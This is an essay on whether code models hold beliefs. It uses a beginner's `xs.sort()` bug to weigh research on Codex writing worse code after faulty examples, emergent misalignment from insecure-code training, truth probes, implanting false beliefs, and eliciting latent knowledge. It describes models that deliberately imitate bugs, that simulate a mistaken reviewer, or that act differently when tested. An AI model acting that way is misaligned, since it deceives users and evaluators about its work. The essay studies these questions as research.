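The line `ys = xs.sort()` is an instruction, like "shut the door", so it is neither true nor false. A programmer might write it because she wrongly believes `sort()` returns a list, or because she knows it doesn't and wants to show students a common mistake. By contrast, someone who sincerely says something false expresses a false belief. A code model's bugs are therefore harder to interpret than a chatbot's false answers to factual questions.

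### What a code model asserts

Code models also write things that can be true or false:

```
xs = [3, 1, 2]
ys: list = xs.sort()  # ys is a sorted copy of xs
assert ys == [1, 2, 3]
```

The comment is false, and so is the type annotation `list`, which Python does not enforce. The assertion on the last line is also false, although it doubles as an instruction to stop the program if the two values differ. Tests can be more ambiguous, because a programmer who writes a test before the program is stating what the program ought to do and expects the test to fail at first. The clearest assertions are a model's explanations to the user, such as "I've stored a sorted copy in `ys`".

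When a model writes a false comment in code, it may not believe the comment. If the file looks like a beginner's work, the model may write the comment because a beginner would, much as an actor speaks a line without believing it.

### Worse code after faulty examples

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced OpenAI's early code model Codex, includes an experiment on this kind of imitation. The researchers wrote a subtly faulty solution to each of 30 short programming problems. One function had to list the planets between two given planets. The faulty version worked when the first planet was closer to the Sun, but for Earth and Mercury it returned nothing instead of Venus. The researchers then gave Codex 158 problems, each preceded by three correct solutions to other problems, three faulty ones, or none.

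Codex wrote worse code after the faulty examples, and the gap was larger for bigger models. Adding a comment that asked for correct code, even if the earlier code had bugs, helped only a little. Since the examples solved other problems, Codex could not simply have copied a wrong answer from them.

The paper describes this as misalignment. Informally, a misaligned system is "capable" of doing what people want but "chooses" not to (the quotation marks are the paper's). More exactly, a model is misaligned if it outputs B where the user would prefer A, although it is capable of

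- outputting A instead, and
- distinguishing situations in which the user wants A from those in which the user wants B.

A model counts as capable of something if, for example, a better prompt or a little further training would make it do it.

This definition requires much less than belief. Codex was capable of writing better code, since it did so after correct examples. But the researchers did not test whether it could tell when a user wants correct code. They assumed that it could learn to do this with a little training. A model that could easily learn a distinction may not be making it now, just as a programmer who could easily learn Java may have no beliefs about Java yet. Codex could therefore be misaligned in this sense without representing that the examples were faulty or that the user wanted something better. The paper's informal language, including a remark that Codex may "deliberately"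 suggest bad code, implies that Codex represented both.

Codex may have represented the faults and continued as a careless author would. In that case, its bad code came from an accurate judgement about the examples. It may instead have responded to superficial signs of careless work, without representing what any of the functions did wrong. The researchers considered whether the faulty examples were so unusual that they disrupted the model, but thought this probably mattered little because GitHub contains plenty of code with such bugs. The larger gap in bigger models, which should be better at detecting subtle bugs, fits the first explanation but doesn't rule out the second. If researchers found a hidden state that represents the examples as faulty, intervening on it could help decide between the two.

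The effect may be weaker in current models, because training on test results penalises a faulty function whatever came before it.

### Models that call themselves misaligned

Beckmann and Butlin (2026) report in *Where is the Mind?* that Jan Betley was training a model on insecure code for another purpose when he happened to ask it about its alignment. The model's answer described it as misaligned. Betley and colleagues then trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, such as programs that let an attacker run database commands by typing them into a form. The resulting model produced violent and deceptive advice on subjects unrelated to programming, while models trained on secure code did not. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

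*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that emergently misaligned models rate themselves as more harmful than the same models do before the training that misaligned them, or after further training has reversed its effects. The researchers did not show the models examples of their own bad behaviour.

These ratings have some marks of a belief about oneself, since they are assertions, are broadly correct, and change when the model's behaviour does. But the behaviour and the ratings could have a common cause. As Beckmann and Butlin explain, training on insecure code seems to push a model's hidden states in a direction associated with malicious characters. Researchers have produced misaligned behaviour by adding this direction to the hidden states and suppressed it by subtracting the direction. Malicious characters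 in fiction often describe themselves as malicious. A model pushed towards such a character might therefore write insecure code and call itself harmful without having any representation of how it writes code.

A better test would use a harmless habit, such as naming every loop variable after a fruit. If a model trained to do this could report the habit without seeing examples of it in its prompt, imitation of a stock character would not explain its answer.

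*Looking Inward* (2024) gives some evidence that models have information about themselves that others lack. Models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same data, and they adjusted their predictions when researchers changed that behaviour. Such predictions may not require a standing belief about oneself, however. A person asked which of two meals she would order can answer by choosing one, without consulting any belief about her tastes. A model might similarly work out what it would do and report the result.

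It is also unclear what "I" refers to when a model outputs "I am misaligned". It could be the trained network, the network as it runs in a particular conversation, or a character the network is simulating.

### A beginner's program and its review

Suppose a file begins with the comment "my first program, sorry if it's bad" and the line `xs = [3, 1, 2]`. A user asks a model to continue it, and the model writes `ys = xs.sort()` and `print(ys[0])`. When the user then asks for a review, the model correctly replies that `sort()` returns `None`, so the last line will crash.

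This could be an ordinary slip, since people also write bugs and notice them when they reread the code. To check, a researcher could replace the opening comment with one that an experienced programmer might write. If the model then wrote `sorted(xs)`, the original mistake was probably imitation. If it still wrote `xs.sort()`, a slip would be more likely.

If it was imitation, the answer to who believed what depends on what the believer is:

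| Possible believer | During the continuation | During the review |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | Believes that `sort()` returns `None`, but this doesn't determine the code | Has the same belief, which now determines the answer |
| Network running in this conversation | Imitates someone who takes `ys` to be a list | Judges that `ys` is `None` |
| Character | The beginner believes that `ys` is a list | The assistant believes that `ys` is `None` |
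| Human authors | Beginners who wrote similar lines believed that `sort()` returns a list | Authors of documentation believed that it returns `None` |

### The characters a model plays

Murray Shanahan and others have described language models as role-playing. On this view, a pretrained model is a simulator that can produce a vast range of characters, depending on the context. The beginner believes that `ys` is a list only in the sense that Hamlet believes his uncle is a murderer. This removes the apparent conflict between the program and the review, but it makes the reviewer fictional too. That seems unsatisfactory, because the review is correct about a real program and the user can act on it.

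Chalmers holds that the assistant is different. *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* quotes him as saying that Claude "doesn't role-play the assistant, it realizes the assistant". Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, questioned this with a transcript in which the model writes "I was born in 1917" as John F. Kennedy. The model generates Kennedy's lines in the same way as the assistant's, but it would be odd to say that it realises Kennedy.

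Beckmann and Butlin reserve the word "persona" for a stable profile of values and traits that recurs across conversations, such as the helpful assistant, and suggest that most other roles are more superficial. One study they discuss found that models could play historical figures convincingly while their internal representations of what is true stayed largely the same, whereas emergent misalignment changed those representations more. Another study found that a direction in a model's internal representations that marks claims as true or false can depend on the persona.

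The beginner is probably a superficial role. If so, the model's hidden states might still represent `ys` as `None` while it writes the faulty line, and we could reasonably say the model was only pretending. If those states instead represented `ys` as a list, and this affected the rest of the program, the case that the beginner's belief was real would be stronger. Researchers would have to examine the hidden states during the continuation, because a correct review afterwards is consistent with both possibilities.

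It is harder to tell whose belief a probe has found when the user wrote the faulty program. Beckmann and Butlin measured how far Qwen 3 32B's hidden states lay along a direction that separates the assistant from other characters. While the model was reading the user's messages, the result hardly depended on which character was writing the replies. They suggest that the model then uses the direction to represent the user. If models do something similar with facts about programs, a probe that detects "`ys` is a list" while the model reads a beginner's code may be detecting what the model takes the beginner to believe.

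### The network and the conversation

The trained network is a natural candidate for having standing beliefs about Python, since the same weights produced both the program and the review. The judgment that `ys` is `None` on line 3 is hard to attribute to the network, because it may also be handling thousands of other programs, in some of which `ys` is a list. Beckmann and Butlin report that Chalmers rejects the network as the believer partly because it doesn't change during a conversation and partly because its behaviour varies too much between contexts.

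The hardware is no better a candidate for the believer, because a company may process successive messages from one conversation in New York, Texas and California, and a single machine may process many conversations at once.

The remaining candidate is the network as it runs in one conversation, wherever the hardware is. This "instance" can have information about the user's program that other instances lack. Chalmers defends a related view in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, that what users talk to is tied to the thread of a conversation. The two views differ when the software switches to another network partway through, because the thread continues but the original instance ends. Beckmann and Butlin argue that the switch creates a new mind, because the second network can't use the first one's internal states and has to process the whole text again. If one network wrote the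 bug in the beginner's program and another wrote the review, the review is no evidence of what the first network represented when it wrote the bug.

Jonathan Birch objects that hardly anything connects one step of a conversation to the next except the text and the weights, which is too little for a lasting believer. Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention also gives each step access to what the network computed at earlier tokens. In Llama 3 70B, predicting the next token after the hundred-and-first draws on

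8 attention heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier tokens = 64,000

such connections. They also tested whether the connections matter, using a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had come to describe itself as conscious. They edited the information stored for the model's own earlier tokens by about 15 per cent but left the text unchanged. Asked ten times who it was, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the edited one called itself a "language model" every time.

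This preliminary result shows that the stored information affects later answers. But Birch could reply that the network normally computes this information from the text and the weights, so it isn't an additional connection. Companies often discard it and rebuild it from the text when a conversation moves to another machine.

A similar edit would still be useful for the beginner's program. Researchers could change the information the network stored for `ys` on the faulty line and then ask for the review. If the review changed to match, that would show it depended on what the network had computed while writing the bug, and would support attributing both the writing and the review to one believer.

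Evidence from outside programming suggests that both the network and the instance matter. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked two models for probabilities, such as the probability that a player in a game was secretly a werewolf. For each case they sampled several lines of reasoning, then several estimates after each one. About half the variation in a model's estimates for the same case depended on which line of reasoning preceded them. Instances of one network can therefore reach different judgements from the same evidence. But responses from one instance still helped predict those of another, as one would expect if they share standing beliefs.

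The believer within a conversation could also be the character. Beckmann and Butlin take seriously the view that a new mind begins whenever the persona changes, which has the advantage that each mind has fairly consistent values and beliefs. They mention Phineas Gage as a case against it. Gage was a railway worker whose personality changed radically after an iron rod went through his brain, but he kept his memories, and people usually regard him as the same person. A new persona can similarly access information stored under the old one. In the example of the beginner's program, this favours treating the instance as the believer, since it can write the bug as an imitation and use the same information in the review.

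### A library of other people's beliefs

The model might have no beliefs, only access to the writings of people who do. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call this view bibliotechnism. On this view, a language model passes on what people have written, as a library or a photocopier does, and the beliefs belong to the people who wrote it. The beginner's program is then unsurprising, since a library can contain both the documentation for `sort()` and many programs that misuse it.

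An obvious objection to the library view is that models write new sentences. Lederman and Mahowald answer on the view's behalf by imagining software that takes the sentence "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and replaces the name with another from its data. The result, "Plato was born in 1564", may be new, but it is still meaningful because its words and structure come from people. They argue that language models' text can get its meaning from human writing in a similar way, because the models reliably turn intelligible training data into intelligible output.

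They then raise a problem they find more serious. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure and write about that person under an invented name. It described the career of "Marion Starlight", who was recognisably Robespierre. The name seems to refer to him, but that reference can't come from the training data if nobody there used the name for him. On standard theories, introducing a name requires an intention to refer, and a library has no intentions. This is some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions, at least for those who attribute such states wherever doing so explains behaviour well.

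Code models constantly invent names, but variable names are less of a problem for the library view. When a model writes `invoice_total = 0`, Python's rules determine what the name refers to. Python's designers meant these rules to cover any variable name, including ones they never thought of. Lederman and Mahowald consider a similar point about thermometers, which can report a temperature nobody has thought of because of what their makers intended. They reply that a language model's developers may not have intended it to produce meaningful text. That reply doesn't work for variables, because the relevant intentions are those of Python's designers.

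The correct review is harder for the library view to explain. An account of how a model's sentences get their meaning doesn't explain why its reviews are so often true, since a sentence such as "Plato was born in 1564" can be meaningful but false. For a common mistake such as `ys = xs.sort()`, the model could repeat what people have written about similar programs, but if the program is new and the bug unusual, no author had a belief about what happens on line 3. A correct review doesn't prove that the model has beliefs, since a calculator also gives correct answers that nobody has believed. But the model must have computed something about the program that its library did not contain.

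## How the content of such states could be found out

Ribeiro and Devanbu's correctness direction ranks working programs above faulty ones in some tests, but it may represent something other than correctness, such as whether the visible tests pass, whether a reviewer would accept the code, or whether the code looks like a lot of other code. Most working programs have all of these properties, so a signal that correlates with one of them tends to correlate with the rest.

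### Programs that separate the candidates

Suppose a user asks for a function `smallest(xs)` that returns the smallest number in any non-empty list of whole numbers. She supplies one test, `assert smallest([1, 2, 3]) == 1`. Her reviewer is competent but wrongly believes that `sort()` returns the sorted list.

| Body of the function | Correct | Passes the visible test | Reviewer accepts it | Looks like common code |
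|---|---|---|---|---|
| `return min(xs)` | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| `return xs[0]` | no | yes | no | yes |
| `ys = xs.sort(); return ys[0]` | no | no | yes | yes |
| `return -max(-x for x in xs)` | yes | yes | yes | no |

The program with `-max` reverses every number's sign, takes the largest and reverses the sign again, which is correct but unusual.

No two columns are the same. A signal for correctness should be high for the programs with `min` and `-max` and low for the other two, while a signal for the reviewer's opinion should be low only for `return xs[0]`.

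Four programs can't rule out every alternative. "Passes tests with [1, 2, 3] and [3, 1, 2]" matches correctness for all four programs in this table. The program `return 1` would distinguish the two properties, because it passes both tests but is wrong for most lists. For any finite set of tests, some program will pass them all and still be wrong.

### Asking the model

The simplest method is to ask the model whether each program is correct, whether it passes the test, whether the reviewer would accept it and whether it looks common. Sixteen right answers would show that the model can distinguish the four properties, but not which of them a particular hidden state represents, since the model may work out each answer only when asked.

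Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, doubt that a model answers questions about its beliefs by consulting its internal states. The model only has to produce a reasonable answer of the kind its training favoured, and anything in the prompt can affect that answer.

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) showed that the prompt can substantially affect a model's accuracy. When several wrongly answered questions were put before the real one, most models' accuracy changed little, but UnifiedQA's fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent. Smolin and Wilder likewise found that a model's stated probabilities depend heavily on the reasoning it has just written.

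Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Chalmers notes that this reasoning is already in sentences, so it needs no translation, but that it often misstates why the model gave its answer and probably leaves a lot out. For example, a model could write `ys = xs.sort()` out of habit and then explain that `sort()` returns a list.

### Probes for truth

Researchers train a truth probe on statements they have labelled true or false. Azaria and Mitchell used about 6,000 statements, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya", on six subjects. They trained probes on five subjects and tested them on the sixth, with fairly impressive results.

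Levinstein and Herrmann repeated this with LLaMA 30B, a 2023 model. Their probes, which had not been trained on statements about science, classified 81 to 83 per cent of them correctly. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", the same probes were right only 37 to 41 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. Levinstein and Herrmann then added the original science statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data. Accuracy on the negated science statements rose only to between 53 and 60 per cent.

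Later research suggests why probes can fail on negated sentences. Friedman and Duede (2026) report in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that Bürger and colleagues found two directions related to truth in language models, a general one and one that is sensitive to whether a sentence is affirmative or negated. Suppose true sentences score +1 and false ones −1 on both directions, but negated sentences have their scores reversed on the sensitive direction only. A probe trained on affirmative sentences could use either direction, because both separate its training data perfectly. If it used the sensitive one, it would be wrong about every negated sentence. Friedman and Duede think many of the problems with negation can be overcome, but they don't think there is a consensus that the models have beliefs.

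Even a probe that handled negation might track something close to truth instead of truth itself. Levinstein and Herrmann's examples include "true and commonly believed", "true or asserted in textbooks" and "accepted by the scientific community". These are hard to separate from truth using ordinary statements, because researchers can train only on sentences whose truth they are sure of, and such sentences are usually also widely accepted.

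Programs make it easier to separate "true" from "commonly believed", because running them gives the right label even where most people would be wrong. The program with `xs.sort()` would help if enough programmers made the reviewer's mistake.

But correct labels create a different problem. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and reversing his answers. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but they aren't his opinions. Suppose a model reliably represents `ys` as a list in programs where it is actually `None`. A probe trained on the correct answers could learn that this state goes with `None`, and its high accuracy would then hide the false belief the researchers most wanted to find.

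### Contrast-consistent search

Burns and colleagues avoid labels altogether. Their method, contrast-consistent search, looks for a direction in the hidden states that behaves as truth should when someone answers the same question "yes" and "no". For the question "Is `ys` `None` on line 3?", it works like this:

1. Write the question once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and record the hidden state at the end of each text.
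2. Do the same for many other questions. Subtract the average "yes" state from every "yes" state and the average "no" state from every "no" state, so that the words themselves make less difference.
3. Train a linear probe that gives the "yes" text a probability p⁺ of being true and the "no" text a probability p⁻.

The training minimises the average over all questions of

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

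The first term of the loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. Without the second term, the probe could get zero loss by answering 0.5 to everything. With both terms, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 0.9 and 0.9 give 1.45.

The loss doesn't depend on the correct answers, so training doesn't push the probe to reverse a model's false beliefs in the way the forecaster reverses his uncle's opinions. The loss also doesn't determine which end of the probe's direction means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both and kept the more accurate one, so the method's accuracy can't fall below 50 per cent.

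Across ten sets of questions, the probe trained without labels was right 71.2 per cent of the time on average. The models' own answers, adjusted for a general bias towards "yes" or "no", were right 67.2 per cent of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7 per cent. Adding wrongly answered examples to the prompt made UnifiedQA's own answers less accurate but did not hurt the probe trained without labels, which scored 82.1 per cent without the examples and 83.8 per cent with them. This fits the idea that UnifiedQA still represented the right answers while imitating the mistakes.

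When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on LLaMA 30B with simple facts and their negations, the loss came close to zero but accuracy was only 50 to 57 per cent. In one layer, the probe gave affirmative sentences an average probability of 0.990 and negated ones 0.012. It had learned to detect the word "not", even though subtracting the averages should have prevented this.

This weakness is partly a matter of logic. For any statement x and any property P,

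Pr(x is true and has P) + Pr(x is false or lacks P) = 1

so a probe for "true and commonly believed" can satisfy the loss as well as a probe for truth. All four columns of the table for `smallest` would do so too. A reviewer either accepts a program or doesn't, so a probe that gave 1 to the right answer about her and 0 to the wrong one would have a loss of zero. What the probe finds depends on which of these properties stands out most in the hidden states. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) makes a similar point. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the "yes" and "no" texts, but the next most prominent one need not be what the model knows.

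### Decoding hidden states into words

A probe can only test for something researchers have already thought of. Newer methods are meant to turn a hidden state directly into language. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) mentions two that produce free text, activation oracles and natural language autoencoders. Ideally, such a decoder would turn a model's hidden state after `return xs[0]` into something like "this returns the first element, so it fails on unsorted lists". That sentence would separate correctness from passing the test without anyone training a probe for either.

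Sutradhar and Roger used a simpler decoder, the Jacobian lens, which gives a score to each token in the model's vocabulary:

token scores = U · norm(Jₗhₗ)

Here hₗ is the hidden state at layer l, and Jₗ is a matrix that approximates how a change at that layer affects the final layer. The model's own last steps, rescaling (norm) and multiplication by the matrix U, then turn the result into token scores.

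They applied it to versions of Qwen3-8B that they had trained to accept any statement in a marked part of the prompt. The training documents covered thousands of invented facts, and each document was preceded by the fact it took for granted. They then tested the models on facts that were not in the training data. On simple questions, the share of responses that relied on the false fact without citing the prompt rose from 9 per cent for the original model to 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after 10,000.

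The lens was meant to show whether these models internally represented the facts as false. In the original model, words such as "false", "wrong" and "incorrect" appeared often when the prompt contained a false fact. In the trained models, these words appeared about as rarely as for true facts.

This is some evidence that the trained models weren't hiding a judgement that the fact was false. It isn't evidence that they judged it true, because a model that used the statement without assessing it could give the same result. The method would also need changes for code, because `False` is an ordinary value in Python and might appear because a function returns it.

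Decoders that write whole sentences could describe a state's content in more detail. But a decoder that can interpret Python could, like a flexible probe, recover the program's text from the hidden state and then work out for itself that `ys` is `None`. Researchers could check for this by adapting Jin and Rinard's control with altered meanings. A decoder's sentence could also be too specific, such as "`ys` is `None`" when the hidden state represents only that indexing `ys` will fail. Researchers would still have to test the sentence by intervening on the state.

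### Implanting a false belief

Researchers can also try to give a model a belief whose content they already know, then see what follows from it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, as if a false claim were true. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on a mix of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. One of the 24 false claims was that cakes should bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F.

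They used three tests to find out how far a fact had spread. The table gives one of their examples for each test, with a possible equivalent for code. The code equivalents use Python's `json.loads` function, which converts text in JSON, a common data format, into Python values. The function raises an error if the text is invalid, and the false fact would be that it returns `None`.

| Test | Cakes bake at 450 °F | `json.loads` returns `None` for invalid text |
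|---|---|---|
| Carry out a task | Write code for a smart oven | Write a program that loads a settings file and uses defaults if the file is invalid |
| Reason about consequences | Describe safety rules in commercial bakeries | Say where a program fails if nobody checks for invalid text |
| Make a rough estimate | Estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment | Estimate how many programs catch errors from this function |

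A model that had only learned to write `if data is None` after `json.loads` might pass the test with the settings file. That pattern alone would not lead it to output claims that a program without this check fails later, when it first uses the result, or that few programs catch errors from the function.

Training on documents worked well on all three tests, except that the most implausible facts had less effect on tasks. Stating the fact in a persuasive prompt also worked well, but editing particular weights did not. Slocum and colleagues also challenged the models by telling them that they had just learned something false and should answer from common sense, and by having another model argue with them for four turns. The models often abandoned facts from the prompt but mostly kept those from training. Longer reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, didn't consistently weaken the trained facts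 either.

Claims that contradicted basic science were less stable. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Like the people Schwitzgebel describes, this model is hard to classify as simply believing the claim or not believing it.

Slocum and colleagues also applied truth probes, trained on ordinary facts, to the models' internal activations. The probes mostly classified the false facts as true and the real ones as false, whether the false facts came from training or from the prompt. This casts doubt on what the probes detect, because the models often abandoned the false facts from the prompt when challenged. The label "true according to this conversation" might fit the probes' results better than "true".

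A stricter test used a smaller Llama model with 20 false and 20 true implanted facts, and 20 facts that the researchers had not implanted. For each fact, they trained a probe to separate true from false on the other 59, then tested it on that fact. The probe detected most of the implanted false facts, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data and three of the five about plausible earlier events.

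The model may not have disbelieved the false facts that the probe detected. The invented documents contained more expressions of surprise than ordinary web pages, and the probe may have detected traces of this. Slocum and colleagues also found that the probe relied partly on features for hypothetical situations. If the model represents some implanted facts the way it represents hypotheses, those representations may be closer to suppositions than to beliefs.

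Success on such tests can also become less informative if developers train for it. Sutradhar and Roger rewarded a model for acting on the false fact without naming the prompt as its source. The model then did better on several tests of belief, but they acknowledge that these results are harder to trust, since the model may have learned to talk as if it believed the fact.

For code, running the program offers a further check. If the model calls `json.loads` on invalid text, it receives an error message that contradicts the implanted fact. A model that believed the fact should then revise the belief or look for an explanation. A model that kept writing `if data is None` as before would seem to have a habit rather than a belief.

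### Training a model to report what it knows

All these methods leave researchers to work out what a state means. It would be more convenient to train the model to report this itself. Christiano, Cotra and Xu posed the problem of how to do so in 2021, under the name "eliciting latent knowledge". The aim is a training method that makes a model honestly report what it believes, even about things its developers can't check.

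The main difficulty is that two very different models could get the same reward in training. A translator puts its own view into an answer, while a simulator gives the answer it predicts the human evaluator would give. Suppose the mistaken reviewer of `smallest` decides which answers earn a reward, and the training programs include `return min(xs)` and `return xs[0]` but nothing that uses `sort()`. She judges all of them correctly, so both models answer correctly and get full reward. They differ only later, on `ys = xs.sort()`, when a translator that knows what `sort()` does will call the program faulty and a simulator will call it correct because the reviewer would.

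Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, put this into mathematics. An answer y to a question about the variable Y is truthful if Y really has the value y. It is honest if y is the model's own best guess, which means that

Pr_A(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr_A(Y = y′ | o) for every possible value y′

where Pr_A stands for the model's own probabilities and o for what it observes. They prove two main results about models that learn to earn the highest possible reward under all conditions. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a model can learn to predict, every such model will be a simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a method that is indifferent between models with full reward may still produce a simulator.

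In the second result (about a perfect evaluator), Friedl and colleagues prove that training on behaviour can't guarantee honesty, but not that honest models are impossible or even unlikely. Real training methods tend to favour whatever is easier to learn, and translating a view the model already has may be easier than simulating a reviewer. But simulating a reviewer may be easier, since a model trained on human writing has already learned a great deal about what people say.

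The proof also assumes that rewards depend only on the model's answers. Developers who could read its beliefs could reward it for reporting them, and Friedl and colleagues suggest research on this kind of feedback. But developers would first need a reliable way to read beliefs.

Another solution for programs is to use an evaluator that isn't a person. The Python interpreter, for example, can check whether `ys` is `None` on line 3, and it wouldn't make the reviewer's mistake. The result about human-like evaluators therefore doesn't apply to programs that researchers can run to the end. A more general result by Friedl and colleagues still applies, because a model could learn some other rule that happens to fit the training data, such as answering truthfully only about short programs. An interpreter also can't determine whether a program does what the user wanted.

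Rewarding correct answers can make a model's false beliefs harder to discover. A model that takes `ys` to be a list may learn from the training that `ys` is `None`. Its answers will then be honest, but they won't reveal what it believed when it wrote the program.

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the model and its developers describe the world with the same variables. Otherwise, it may be unclear what an honest answer would be. For example, if a model is asked whether `ys` is `None` but represents only that indexing `ys` will fail, neither "yes" nor "no" exactly reports its view.

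### Solving for beliefs

Philosophers have faced a similar problem with people. In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), David Lewis imagined that we know everything about a man named Karl as a physical system, and must work out from those facts what he believes, what he wants and what his words mean. Donald Davidson had set a harder version the year before, in which the interpreter knows only how the person behaves.

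Lewis did not think anyone could actually do this, because nobody has that much information about a person. As Chalmers points out, researchers do have nearly complete information about the computations in an AI system. He therefore proposes a practical version, which he calls thought logging. A thought logger would take the facts about a system's computations, and if necessary about its surroundings, and produce a running list of its most important propositional attitudes. For the three-line program with `ys = xs.sort()`, part of the log might read:

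```
Goal: the program prints the smallest element.
Judge (credence 0.9): ys is a list on line 3.
Judge (credence 0.9): line 3 prints 1.
```

Chalmers suggests adding a reason log and a mechanism log. The reason log would record that the judgement about the output is based on the judgement about `ys`, and the mechanism log would list the hidden states responsible for each judgement.

Researchers could use a log like this to tell a false belief about `sort()` from a deliberate imitation of a beginner, because the model would have a different goal when imitating. Current methods are far from producing such a log. Probes need a list of propositions in advance, and the usual kinds of probe don't distinguish beliefs from goals or suppositions. A complete log would also be impossible, since someone who believes that `ys` is a list arguably also believes that `ys` is a list or it is raining, and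 so on endlessly. Chalmers would restrict the log to active judgements or to the most significant attitudes.

Nobody has a complete theory of which computational facts give a state its content. On many theories, content also depends on a system's surroundings. If a library changes what a function returns, the same hidden state might be either a true belief about the old version or a false one about the new version. A log of the model's beliefs would have to record which version the belief is about, and the hidden state alone may not determine that.

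### Varying the context

Friedman and Duede think research on the attitudes of language models has relied too much on looking inside the models. Their main example is the difference between belief and acceptance, which they take from Michael Bratman. Accepting something means treating it as settled when deciding how to act, whether or not one believes it. A programmer writing a quick prototype may accept that every input file is valid. She would not accept this if she were writing software for a hospital, even with the same evidence about the files.

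Belief and acceptance can both guide action, apply to many subjects and be fairly consistent, so a state could meet Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions without being a belief. But beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, whereas acceptance changes with what is at stake. Friedman and Duede argue that typical probes are too coarse to detect this difference, and that researchers need to observe how a model behaves as its circumstances change. They suggest varying the model's training and standing instructions, the prompt, the tools it can use, and how much of the earlier conversation it can access.

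Neuroscientists studying weakly electric fish mapped how the fish respond to electrical signals that cover the whole body. They learned only by watching the fish catch prey that these signals mainly serve communication and that prey produce signals covering only a small area. When they applied small-area signals, they found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. Similarly, a probe trained on short, finished programs might miss a state that matters only when a model is repairing a large program.

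Friedman and Duede also argue that scientists can answer many practical questions about language models from behaviour, without deciding whether the models have beliefs. That may be enough for someone who only needs to know when a model's code is safe to use. But behaviour alone can't show which of the rival contents a model's states have. A model that simulates the reviewer behaves like an honest one until someone tries a program that she would misjudge, and even then researchers may miss the difference because they share her mistake. Friedman and Duede themselves say a model might behave differently when it detects a test.

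They don't reject internal methods, however, and the two approaches can be combined. Suppose a model leaves out a check for invalid files in a prototype but includes it in software for a hospital. It may have accepted the files as valid when writing the prototype but not the hospital software. Or it may have believed they were valid in both cases and added the check because a mistake in a hospital could do serious harm. To tell which, researchers could look for a state that represents the files as valid, confirm with interventions that the model uses it, and compare the two cases. If the state was equally strong in both, the model probably became more cautious without changing its view of the files. If it was present only in the prototype, "acceptance" would describe the state better.
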